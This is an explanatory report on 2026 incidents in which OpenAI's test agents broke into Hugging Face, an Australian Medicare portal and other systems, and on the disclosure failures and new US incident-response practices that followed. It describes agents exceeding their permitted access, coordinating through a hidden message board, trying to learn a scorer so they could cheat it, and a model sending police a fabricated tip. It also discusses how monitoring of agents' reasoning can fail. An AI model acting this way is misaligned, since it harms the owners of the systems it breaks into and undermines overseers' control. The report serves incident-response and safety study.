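There were reasons to consider whether OpenAI's own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by a system of autonomous AI agents that seemed to be built on security research tools. The agents had taken thousands of actions over a weekend from many short-lived test environments. OpenAI had been running agents in hacking tests that same weekend, and twelve days before the enquiry its staff had found that one of the company's own services had been compromised during such tests.

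OpenAI does not say in its report who contacted Hugging Face, what that person knew about the tests or whether they were following written instructions. The staff who deal with suppliers may well not have known what the research teams were running. The enquiry shows that OpenAI treated the news as a supplier's breach, but not that anyone was following a playbook in doing so.

Hugging Face's staff suspected that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. In both cases, a person would have set out to attack the company. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI seems to have considered the actual cause, which was that a developer had lost track of its own test.

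OpenAI found its connection to the Hugging Face break-in while investigating something else. After the alert on 19 July, its staff discovered Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files they had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and its investigators had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the exchange from OpenAI's conference talk.

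Each company therefore had part of the information, and they recognised the match the day they compared details. They might have recognised it on 17 July if OpenAI had also asked for the times of the attack and the servers involved, then checked them against its own tests. That depends on how much Hugging Face's investigators had found by then, which neither company has made clear.

An earlier answer could have limited the damage at OpenAI, though it would not have helped Hugging Face, whose staff had already stopped the intrusion. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 14:43 agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and they later gained administrator control of a research cluster. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. If someone had made the connection on 17 July and shut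 the tests down, the agents could not have read the secrets or taken control of the cluster.

### Warnings that people saw

OpenAI's team noticed some of the earlier warning signs in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. These were forbidden internet access and a message board where agents that were supposed to work separately left notes for one another.

On 27 June a monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and learned that the agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI does not give their reasons. A plausible one is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so the alert seemed to need no further explanation once they knew its source. The operators at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake when they attributed a pipe's high temperature to a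 small leak they already knew about. Neither group checked whether the cause it knew about fully explained what it saw.

The response on 5 July was more thorough. Constant activity by the agents had taken down the software service, and while restoring it, staff found that someone had gained administrator access. They took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used to gain control. The next day they reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software. This followed the established practice of vulnerability disclosure, which means telling a software owner privately about a flaw so that it can be fixed. OpenAI had a familiar procedure for a software flaw and carried it out within about a day.

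Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC. Rebuilding the service had incidentally wiped the message board, but the agents soon made another. Staff had fixed the flaw they found but had not addressed the agents' habit of searching for new ones.

The leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know the message board existed, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published with the technical report. A research team had seen it in May, and on-call staff had learned of it in June. This resembles Grenfell, where the control room knew about smoke on the upper floors but the commanders outside did not. If the leaders had known, they might have asked why the agents were cooperating, and whether it was safe to restart the tests just because the service was working again.

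OpenAI attributes part of the problem to its categories, writing in the technical report that agents' behaviour does not always fit "neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". The May observation could be explained as a research curiosity, the June alert as a side effect of the test, and the July outage as a software fault with a security hole. Each explanation was reasonable by itself, and none required anyone to look at the three events together.

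Jake Williams, an outside critic quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), said OpenAI clearly knew that its agents were exploiting the software service, and called its failure to add monitoring "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI restricted the service after 5 July, so staff did not ignore the problem, but Williams is right about the monitoring. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and was not running them on the tests that led to the break-in.

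OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is probably optimistic, because engineers improved the monitors using what they learned from this incident. It also assumes that people would have acted on the alert, but when they received one on 27 June, they investigated it and let the test continue.

OpenAI expressed slightly different degrees of regret about not responding earlier in two accounts published the same day. In the technical report, it said that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while in the shorter account it said they "should have".

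### Hugging Face's response without a known attacker

Hugging Face had to act without knowing who was attacking it. Its staff closed the flaws that had let the intruder in, cancelled the stolen credentials, removed the intruder and rebuilt the affected machines. They also hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police. OpenAI had not yet realised its role when Hugging Face contacted the FBI, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

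Most of these measures work whether the intruder is a criminal gang, a foreign government or a runaway test. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had left behind code from their test, and responders could not tell it from real rootkits, programs that give an intruder hidden control of a computer. Rebuilding was expensive, but it meant responders did not have to decide which pieces were dangerous.

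The forensic work went less smoothly. Staff had more than 17,000 recorded events from the intruder to analyze, so they gave the attack commands to leading commercial AI models. The models' safety filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one and blocked the requests.

Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. They estimated that this let them do in hours what would usually take days. Running the model on their own computers also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. They advised other organisations to choose and test such a model before an incident.

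An exercise could easily have missed this problem, because a commercial model that analyses a harmless sample log may still refuse to analyse real attack code. A useful drill would have to include such code. Lee adds that responders still need a model they have already tried, even if they have an arrangement to request an exception from a model's provider.

He also writes that most incident playbooks are written on the assumption that attackers pause between stages, tire of failed attempts and leave genuine evidence behind. None of this was true in this attack. Lee helped write an early post-mortem of the incident and asks readers to discount his enthusiasm for it, but he and his co-authors drew on a first-hand account from the people who responded at Hugging Face.

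Hugging Face also had weaknesses. Each early sign of the agents' activity was too faint on its own to trigger an alarm. The intrusion ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face's first announcement was fairly clear about what staff did not know. They had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but were still checking whether customers' data was affected. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, records that they later concluded the intruder had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected to hacking tests.

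### Ordinary skills and an unusual source

OpenAI's response after 19 July also relied on established skills, and this general preparation made up for some of the earlier failure to recognise the incident. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. Evidence that staff had saved led them to Hugging Face's credentials. When they took the routine step of asking Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, the two companies discovered that they were investigating the same attack.

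SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the attacker's speed and autonomy as new, and the older advice about isolating code and limiting credentials as still applicable. That is a fair summary from the victim's side. For OpenAI, where the attack came from also mattered, because it gave the company abilities and duties that responders to a break-in do not normally have.

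OpenAI could stop the attack at its source, while Hugging Face could only keep the agents out of its own systems. Stopping it took several steps. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of research models mainly responsible. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the model itself and of others derived from it, and on 29 July it shut down one more version from the family that staff had missed. A developer that wants to withdraw a model quickly needs an up-to-date list of every copy and where it is running.

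OpenAI also had a written record of the attackers' reasoning, which investigators of ordinary intrusions rarely get. It gave about 1,300 agent transcripts to METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control. Forlini reports that they identified about 1,200 agents on the message board, some 700 of which joined the attack.

The victim of an intrusion mainly has to find out what happened to its own systems, but OpenAI also had to find everyone its agents had harmed. This required going through the agents' outgoing activity and contacting the owners of the accounts and systems the agents had used, many of whom might not have noticed anything. Because OpenAI was investigating harm it was responsible for, outsiders had more reason than usual to want an independent check.

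### Public statements and corrections

OpenAI went public with a statement on 21 July, one day after making the connection. The statement described the findings as preliminary and promised more (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI later added dated updates above the original text, so readers can see what changed.

| Subject | Statement of 21 July | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| The more capable model involved | A "pre-release model" | A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (28 July) |
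| Others affected | Hugging Face only | Also four accounts on four other services, and a few more in other tests (28 July) |
| How OpenAI noticed | Its security team found the activity internally | An alert about its own systems on 19 July, connected to Hugging Face the next day (26 August) |
| What the agents wanted | Solutions to the test | Mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it (METR and Redwood, 26 August) |
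| Earlier warning signs | Not mentioned | Break-ins to OpenAI's own systems (5 August); the May observation and the 27 June decision (26 August) |

The statement about how OpenAI noticed the intrusion was the most misleading. Its security team did detect unusual activity, but inside OpenAI's own network and six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended. A reader of the first statement could reasonably have thought OpenAI's monitoring had caught the attack on Hugging Face.

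The reported motive changed because better evidence became available. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce the test's answers. The agents broke into Hugging Face mostly to find out how the automated scorer worked, in case it rejected answers obtained by cheating. According to OpenAI, its own version of the test did not include the check that the agents were trying to defeat. Investigators could hardly have established this in a day, and delaying the announcement for it would have been wrong.

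OpenAI's failure to disclose the earlier warnings is harder to excuse. Its security staff had handled the 5 July incident themselves, so the company could have mentioned it on 21 July. Outsiders first heard about the earlier break-ins two weeks later, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The decision to let the test continue on 27 June became public three weeks after that.

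At first, OpenAI also did not specify what data the agents accessed, how long they had access before anyone noticed, or which software was vulnerable, as The Record noted. Three days after the first statement, under pressure from industry executives, OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a technical report but gave no date. The report appeared 36 days after the first statement.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, Forlini reports. Their review therefore covers the agents' behaviour during the attack but not the missed warnings of May and June or the company's response after 13 July. Outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped check OpenAI's main findings, but OpenAI was paying them. OpenAI's account of who knew what, and when, has had less independent scrutiny than its account of what the agents did. More may come out in legal investigations.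 Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI by the time the report appeared, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### New rules for stopping a test

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It is adding a procedure for misalignment, cases where a model pursues something other than what its developers intended. The procedure will specify which behaviour staff must report upwards, which teams must respond, and who can pause a test, isolate systems or approve a restart. The listed triggers include attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised cooperation between agents, and bypassing another organisation's security.

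Severe alerts from the monitors that read agents' reasoning now page OpenAI staff at any hour. If the responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity that triggered it. The company is also working on systems that would end a test automatically if nobody answers, and on tools to stop every test of a particular type at once.

The new rule reverses the presumption that seems to have applied on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Responders who had confirmed that agents were scanning the network could not have dismissed the alert as false. If OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, they would have had to pause the test two weeks before the break-in. However, OpenAI was still developing its severity levels in August.

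The same deadline would have helped on 19 July, when a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come at 12:33 UTC, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. But that alert came from a general security tool rather than a monitor of the agents' reasoning, and responders first had to work out which activity had caused it. The planned tools for stopping whole groups of tests would matter more here than the deadline.

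A rule to pause a hacking test after an alert is easier to justify than an early evacuation at Grenfell, where leaving could also kill people. A pause wastes researchers' time and computing power, so OpenAI can accept many false alarms. Managers might still be tempted to raise the threshold if alarms interrupt work every night. The rule would be more credible if OpenAI published how often staff paused a test and how often they overrode an alert.

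The triggers also reflect the incident that had just happened. Unauthorised cooperation between agents was an obvious trigger to add after the discovery of a secret message board, but the next problem may involve an agent acting alone. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may look different. The 30-minute rule works better for unfamiliar incidents than the list of triggers does, because responders can pause a test before they know what the agent is doing, if a monitor flags the agent's behaviour as severe.

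OpenAI gives the least detail about warning the people its agents have harmed. Under the new procedure, someone will have authority over notifying affected parties "where appropriate", but OpenAI's published description sets no deadline and does not explain how staff should find the right person to contact. Contacting the affected party was relatively easy in July, because Hugging Face had already discovered the intrusion and the two companies were in touch. It is harder when the owner of the affected system has noticed nothing, as OpenAI learned after its continuing review found an intrusion into an Australian Medicare portal.

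## How OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare portal intrusion

In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents entered a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. The agency found out in September from an email to an inbox where the public can report software flaws.

OpenAI presented the intrusion as a flaw in the agency's software, and the agency's staff handled it as one. Nine days passed before anyone told the prime minister's office that an American company's AI had broken into a government server.

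### A question about skin medicines

The agent was an experimental internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal agency. Between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States), it turned to the Medicare portal.

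Researchers use the portal to look up aggregate figures. The agent found that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public page, without an account or password. It read internal files and settings, then created a small test file and read it back, which showed that it could also change things on the server.

The damage was small. The portal holds no patient records and is separate from the systems that handle claims. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later called the intrusion "not super-sophisticated", which suggests that a moderately skilled criminal could have done the same. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why government systems had not detected the agent.

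### The month before the email

On 23 November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age, a magazine published by the Australian Computer Society, used them to reconstruct the events day by day. The table breaks down the delay, using Australian dates.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the intrusion to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 at most |
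| From the record to the email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 at least |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| From there to the public announcement | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

The email therefore came 83 days after the intrusion. Qubit's *„Üdv, az OpenAI biztonsági csapata* (2026) gives 84 days because it counts from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email.

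While reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its agent had been inside an Australian government server. Its security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August. On 1 September Sam Altman, the chief executive, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and reportedly did not mention it. Altman may not have known about it yet, which would mean OpenAI had not told him before the meeting.

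OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September. It was five paragraphs long and began, "We are notifying you of a security vulnerability identified during our review", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’*. The email recommended that the agency investigate the vulnerability, offered to brief its security staff, and was signed "Best, OpenAI Security Team".

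OpenAI explained in its email that one of its models had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, and listed what the model had done there. A careful reader could have worked out that this was an intrusion, but OpenAI did not use the word "intrusion" in the passages reporters have quoted.

White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Kwon told parliament staff had seen "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. This is plausible, but engineers do not seem to have written the email alone. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, citing Guardian Australia, reports that OpenAI's legal and security teams used AI to help write parts of it, and that people checked the final version and sent it. If lawyers were involved, someone could have asked whether a public inbox was the right place to send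 the news.

### How people report software flaws

Vulnerability disclosure usually starts when someone outside an organisation notices a flaw in its software. The finder reports it privately, often to an address the owner publishes for such reports. The owner's technical staff check that the flaw is real, judge how serious it is and fix it. Meanwhile, the finder keeps quiet, because criminals could use the details. The two sides may agree on a publication date, and many finders set a deadline of about 90 days to give the owner a reason to hurry.

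OpenAI had followed this procedure in July, when it told JFrog about a flaw in JFrog's software that agents had exploited. The procedure suited that case because JFrog only needed to fix its product. The agents had attacked a copy of the software on OpenAI's own systems, so JFrog, unlike Services Australia, had no break-in of its own to investigate.

The procedure works partly because the finder has normally done nothing wrong, so the owner can take the report more or less at face value and concentrate on the software. After a break-in, the owner also has to preserve evidence, take legal advice and check the intruder's account against its own records. OpenAI was describing the conduct of its own agent, so it had an interest in how serious the incident looked. Services Australia's staff searched their logs for anything the agent had done that OpenAI had left out, and were still searching on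 18 September.

Calling the message a vulnerability report also led the staff to spend the first working days confirming that the flaw existed, although OpenAI had just told them that an agent had used it. A more urgent question was whether anyone else had used it in the twelve weeks since.

The inbox also determined who read the message. Technical staff are the right people to judge a flaw in a statistics portal, but they are less suited to deciding whether an AI company may have broken Australian law, or whether ministers should hear about it before their next meeting with that company.

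OpenAI could have written: "On 19 June an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into your Medicare statistics server. It ran commands, read internal files and wrote a test file. Please keep your logs and call us on this number at any hour." Almost all of this was also in the email OpenAI sent, but nobody could mistake this version for a tip from someone uninvolved in the intrusion.

Better wording could have helped only after someone opened the message. A member of OpenAI's team in Australia could have telephoned.

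### Nine days inside the government

Services Australia's cybersecurity staff found the email at 2.12 p.m. on Friday 11 September, during what they called a daily sweep of the inbox. It had been there for 35 and a half hours, so Thursday's sweep probably missed it. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said the inbox received a lot of spam.

The team began assessing the report that afternoon and started testing the flaw on Monday. Its head, Garrett McDonald, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about a potential vulnerability. By Tuesday 15 September, specialists who test systems by attacking them had helped confirm the flaw was real. The team escalated the incident but rated its impact as low.

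The agency informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's digital intelligence agency, that afternoon and took the portal offline at 6 p.m., more than five and a half days after OpenAI sent its warning.

The news then reached the politicians slowly. On Wednesday officials decided that McDonald would tell Gallagher's office about it the next day, at a regular catch-up. After that briefing, Gallagher asked for an urgent formal meeting. The written submission her office received on Friday again described the incident as low impact, and stated that it had no regulatory implications. On Saturday 19 September, her staff told the offices of the prime minister, the deputy prime minister and several other ministers.

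The low rating was reasonable as a judgement about the data. Marles also told reporters that the impact was "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the rating seems to have determined how quickly officials passed on the news. The incident mattered to ministers because of who had broken in and how, and it may have been the first time an AI agent had hacked a government website. A scale based on harm to data does not measure these things. By the following week the government was asking whether anyone had committed an offence, which is hard to reconcile with the incident having no regulatory implications.

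Australia had also set up an AI Safety Institute in early 2026. At 4.24 p.m. on 19 September, someone in Gallagher's office texted McDonald to ask whether his agency had involved the institute. He replied that it had not, because his team had concentrated on verifying the incident, limiting the damage and searching for further signs of intrusion. The staffer suggested informing the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". McDonald's priorities were sensible for a cybersecurity team, but his agency apparently had no step in its process for bringing in the AI specialists when the intruder was an AI agent.

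OpenAI caused more of the delay than the government did. Albanese would have known nine days sooner if OpenAI had phoned the prime minister's office on 10 September. Sending the same clumsy email on 12 August would have got the warning to Australia 29 days sooner, even with the same delays from the spam folder and the weekend.

### Who would announce it first

On the morning of Friday 18 September, one of Gallagher's staff emailed McDonald about six other incidents that OpenAI had just disclosed. OpenAI had also said how soon it would publish more, and the staffer asked whether the Medicare intrusion would be among them. McDonald later wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to make anything public "without mutual agreement".

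This request for silence is normal in vulnerability disclosure, because silence protects the owner until the flaw is fixed. But by 18 September the portal had been offline for three days. Staying quiet still gave the agency time to look for similar weaknesses elsewhere, but it also gave ministers time to prepare. The other ministers' offices heard the next day. The risk that OpenAI would announce the intrusion first may have sped up the response, although Gallagher had called for an urgent meeting before the staffer raised that risk.

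Albanese announced the intrusion from New York on 24 September, Australian time. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it notified Australia unacceptable.

The government's announcement was also partly wrong. Marles said that the agents' contact with three other Australian health and crime statistics websites appeared to be "entirely normal". Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that agents had used an exposed access key to get settings and survey statistics from a Victorian health reporting system. It later added a fifth organisation, the New South Wales parks service. Marles was passing on the best information he had, and saying nothing until every detail was settled would have been worse.

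### OpenAI's apology

OpenAI apologised for both the intrusion and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September in the United States. Kwon repeated the apology in person before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Altman had declined to attend, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026).

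Kwon said OpenAI had wanted "to understand more of the facts" before speaking to the organisations affected. He said the company had learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information, and to make sure several parts of a government heard. OpenAI would notify them immediately in future. It was also extending its review of old tests back to November 2025.

He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the intrusion if OpenAI had not written to it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This counts in OpenAI's favour, because a company that expected to get away with silence could have said nothing. A harsh reaction to a late admission may also encourage the next company to stay silent. Both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told the committee they would welcome a legal duty to report such incidents,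 which would make silence riskier.

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had looked for similar intrusions into Australian government systems and found none. He said that if it had found one, it would have reported it "within a matter of days, or sooner".

### The case for waiting

OpenAI was searching for misbehaviour in about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records covering billions of test and training runs. It used AI models to flag suspicious activity for people to examine, which cost more than $500,000 a day. By early October it had informed more than 100 organisations around the world.

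A search that large requires some checking before each warning. Suppose the models flagged 1,000 possible intrusions and 100 were real. If OpenAI reported every flag without checking it first, 900 organisations would investigate intrusions that hadn't happened, and some of the other 100 might not take the warning seriously.

Recipients also differ on when they want to be told. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said some wanted "a really deep analysis" first, while others wanted to know as soon as OpenAI did. He spoke on 15 October, after Singapore had asked AI companies to share incident details immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

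These are good reasons for taking a long time to find an intrusion, but weaker ones for waiting another month after finding it. OpenAI attributed that month to "validating and investigating the facts", in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. But it takes far less evidence to establish that an agent ran commands on somebody's server than to establish everything it read. Lehane conceded that OpenAI should have been much faster.

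The email was also unreliable, despite the extra month. OpenAI wrote on 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, meaning passwords or access keys. Officials repeated this in the submission to Gallagher on 18 September. In its account later that month, OpenAI said the model had accessed some credentials. This matters because an agency that knows an intruder has seen its passwords can change them.

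A short first notice followed by a fuller report would suit both kinds of recipient. OpenAI could first tell the owner that an agent had entered a particular server on a particular date, and that it had not yet ruled out access to passwords. An owner who wanted a complete analysis could wait for the report, while one who preferred to act immediately could start checking its logs. This would cause an occasional false alarm, and perhaps some embarrassment when the report contradicts the first notice.

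It is unclear whether OpenAI has adopted this approach. Nine days after Kwon endorsed sharing partial information, Lehane said the company contacts an organisation immediately "when we're confident that we've identified something", but he did not commit to a deadline. The two statements are compatible if staff need to be confident only that an intrusion happened. If they must also be confident about what the agent took, notification could again take a month.

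### How typical was the delay?

The best available count comes from Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems. Its ledger, described in IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, contained 59 publicly reported incidents on 30 October in which AI agents did something harmful that their operators had not intended. The incidents occurred between July 2025 and September 2026, and the median time from an agent's first action to a company's disclosure was 70 days.

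By that measure the Medicare intrusion took longer than most to become public, at 97 days compared with 10 for the Hugging Face attack. But Manifold has a commercial interest in the subject, and the median depends on how incidents get into the ledger.

The ledger omits incidents that companies have not disclosed, including any they never noticed. It also includes recent incidents only if they were disclosed quickly. For example, if an agent broke into a server on 1 September, the incident could be in the ledger by 30 October only if the company disclosed it within 59 days, which is less than the median delay. Both gaps probably make the typical delay look shorter than it is.

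Searches of old records have the opposite effect. If OpenAI finds an intrusion from November 2025 and announces it the next day, the incident will still enter the ledger with a delay of most of a year. The median could therefore rise because companies are looking harder for past incidents. The time between discovering an intrusion and privately telling the victim would be a better measure of a company's conduct. In the Medicare case that time was at least 29 days, and the 70-day median cannot show whether this was unusual.

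The published accounts also leave out a lot. Manifold found that companies had fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of incidents, and the exact model and version in 12%. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, suggested the public catalogue of software flaws as a rough guide to what a disclosure should contain. That catalogue would help with the technical details, but its entries describe flaws in products, and a victim also needs to know what the agent did on its server.

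Delays like OpenAI's are common outside the AI industry too. Australia's federal auditor examined 165 data breaches that Services Australia had reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. In 117 of them, or 71%, the agency took 50 days or more after learning of the breach to report it, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The cases are not equivalent, because the agency was reporting to a regulator and had not broken into anyone's systems. But the law required it to assess suspected breaches within 30 days, and its internal audit found that it was missing that deadline.

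## Incident rules written after the summer of 2026

When OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, it used the established procedure for reporting a software flaw. AI developers had no equally established way to tell an organisation that their own agent had broken in. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices that cover such cases. The agencies were CISA; the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards; and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence.

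NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. In the document, "super intelligence", or SI, means AI. ExecutiveGov reported that a recent executive order had required federal agencies to use the term in official documents.

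Work on the practices began before the attack on Hugging Face, though they appeared three months after it and could easily have been a plan for the next attack of that kind. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, quotes the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for adding AI incidents to existing response plans to minimize the damage a failure would do to critical services.

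The summer's incidents still influenced the guidance. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the isolated environments where developers test models. Its advice on technical containment, such as limiting what agents can reach and keeping them to intended communication channels, closely fits what went wrong at OpenAI. Its definitions and later stages are more general.

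### What counts as a control incident

An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and those actions compromise the limits the operator set on the task or the means by which people oversee it. A near-miss stops short of this but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

This is much broader than California's SB 53, which mostly requires an injury or enormous damage. An incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. The operator's limits can be implicit, so a developer can't excuse a break-in by pointing out that nobody told the agent to stay out of government servers. OpenAI observed in May that agents were reaching the internet without permission, which would probably have counted as a control incident, and at least as a near-miss.

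The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, but agents can also cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by moving physical equipment, contacting outsiders or making payments without authority.

Something like this had already happened. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Anthropic said one of its models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July and nobody detected it for 72 days. The police may well have received the tip through an ordinary public channel. If so, a search for compromised computers would have found nothing.

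The word "significant" leaves developers a lot of discretion. The agencies want each developer to set its own criteria for severity, and list a common scoring system as future work. They also say some of the practices may apply only to incidents above a certain severity. A developer with a scale like the one Services Australia used for the Medicare intrusion could give a similar intrusion a low score and decide it need not do much.

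### After the alarm

The ten practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Preparation includes drills, which matter because staff will rarely see a real incident. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports that one laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. The agencies also ask developers to write a policy that sets out responses to "defined scenarios", and to build tools that can quickly stop an agent. The tools should also work in scenarios that the policy doesn't define.

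National Law Review summarises the later stages. In the response stage, developers automatically shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones and cancel any passwords or keys the agents reached. They save the model, its environment and tamper-resistant logs, including the actions that controls blocked. People verify the main facts, and models from a different family cross-check them, because a closely related model could share the faults of the one under investigation.

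Recovery starts with rebuilding from clean copies. Before restarting, developers check that the monitors, logs and shutdown tools work, and record the risks they are accepting. They also test whether the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did.

The replay tests the controls against the last incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop said AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. Replaying recorded actions avoids this problem, but a good result shows only that the controls would stop those actions. An agent that meets the same obstacle again might try something else, and checking the shutdown tools is better preparation for that.

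If the incident happened during training, the repair itself can do harm, because models learn from what training rewards or penalises. If a developer penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned breaking a rule, the model might learn to break the rule without mentioning it. The agencies therefore ask for a recovery that neither reinforces the bad behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

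The reporting stage covers three audiences:

- **Affected parties:** developers notify the owners of systems their agents compromised or exploited, even if those systems were only a route to somewhere else. They share timelines and transcripts with the owners' responders.
- **Government:** developers make any reports the law requires, including to CISA and the police. They then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses, concentrating on what the agent did without permission and why.
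- **The public:** developers share details where appropriate "as early as feasible", a phrase in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

Reporting comes last in the list, but National Law Review describes it as continuing throughout an incident. This matters because a team that worked through the stages in order could finish rebuilding its own systems before it warned anyone else. If OpenAI had followed these practices with Services Australia, the agency's staff would have had a transcript, rather than a five-paragraph email, to compare with their logs.

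### Acting before the cause is known

The table separates the steps that responders can take immediately from those for which they need to know what happened.

| Step | Do responders need to know the cause? |
|---|---|
| Stop the agent and pause similar ones | No |
| Save the logs and the model | No |
| Cancel the passwords and keys it reached | No |
| Warn the owners of affected systems | No |
| Look for an outside attacker | Yes, to know whether there is one |
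| Decide whether this is a control incident | Yes |
| Send NIST and the NSA a control-incident report | Yes |
| Choose what to change before restarting | Yes |

The first four steps, like the symptom-based procedures in nuclear plants, do not have to wait for a diagnosis.

The agencies' definition of "uninstructed" makes classification harder. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. A footnote gives two examples of instructed actions, those caused by a prompt injection (a command that an attacker hides in something the agent reads) and those taken by a model that somebody deliberately built to misbehave. The agencies do not treat either as the primary cause of a control incident.

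This exclusion keeps investigators from mistakenly studying an incident as something the agent did unprompted when a hidden command in a web page caused it. In that case, the developer should look for whoever put the command there and improve how the agent handles untrusted text.

During the incident, however, responders may not know whether anyone instructed the agent. BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, makes this objection in a sponsored article for BleepingComputer that Lebanon24 summarises. Investigators often don't know the agent's intent at that point, but they do have the account it used, its permissions and a record of its actions. The article therefore recommends asking whose credentials the agent used before asking why it acted.

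BeyondTrust has an interest in directing attention to credentials, but this order makes sense. Staff may be able to identify an account in minutes, whereas METR and Redwood Research needed about 1,300 transcripts to work out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

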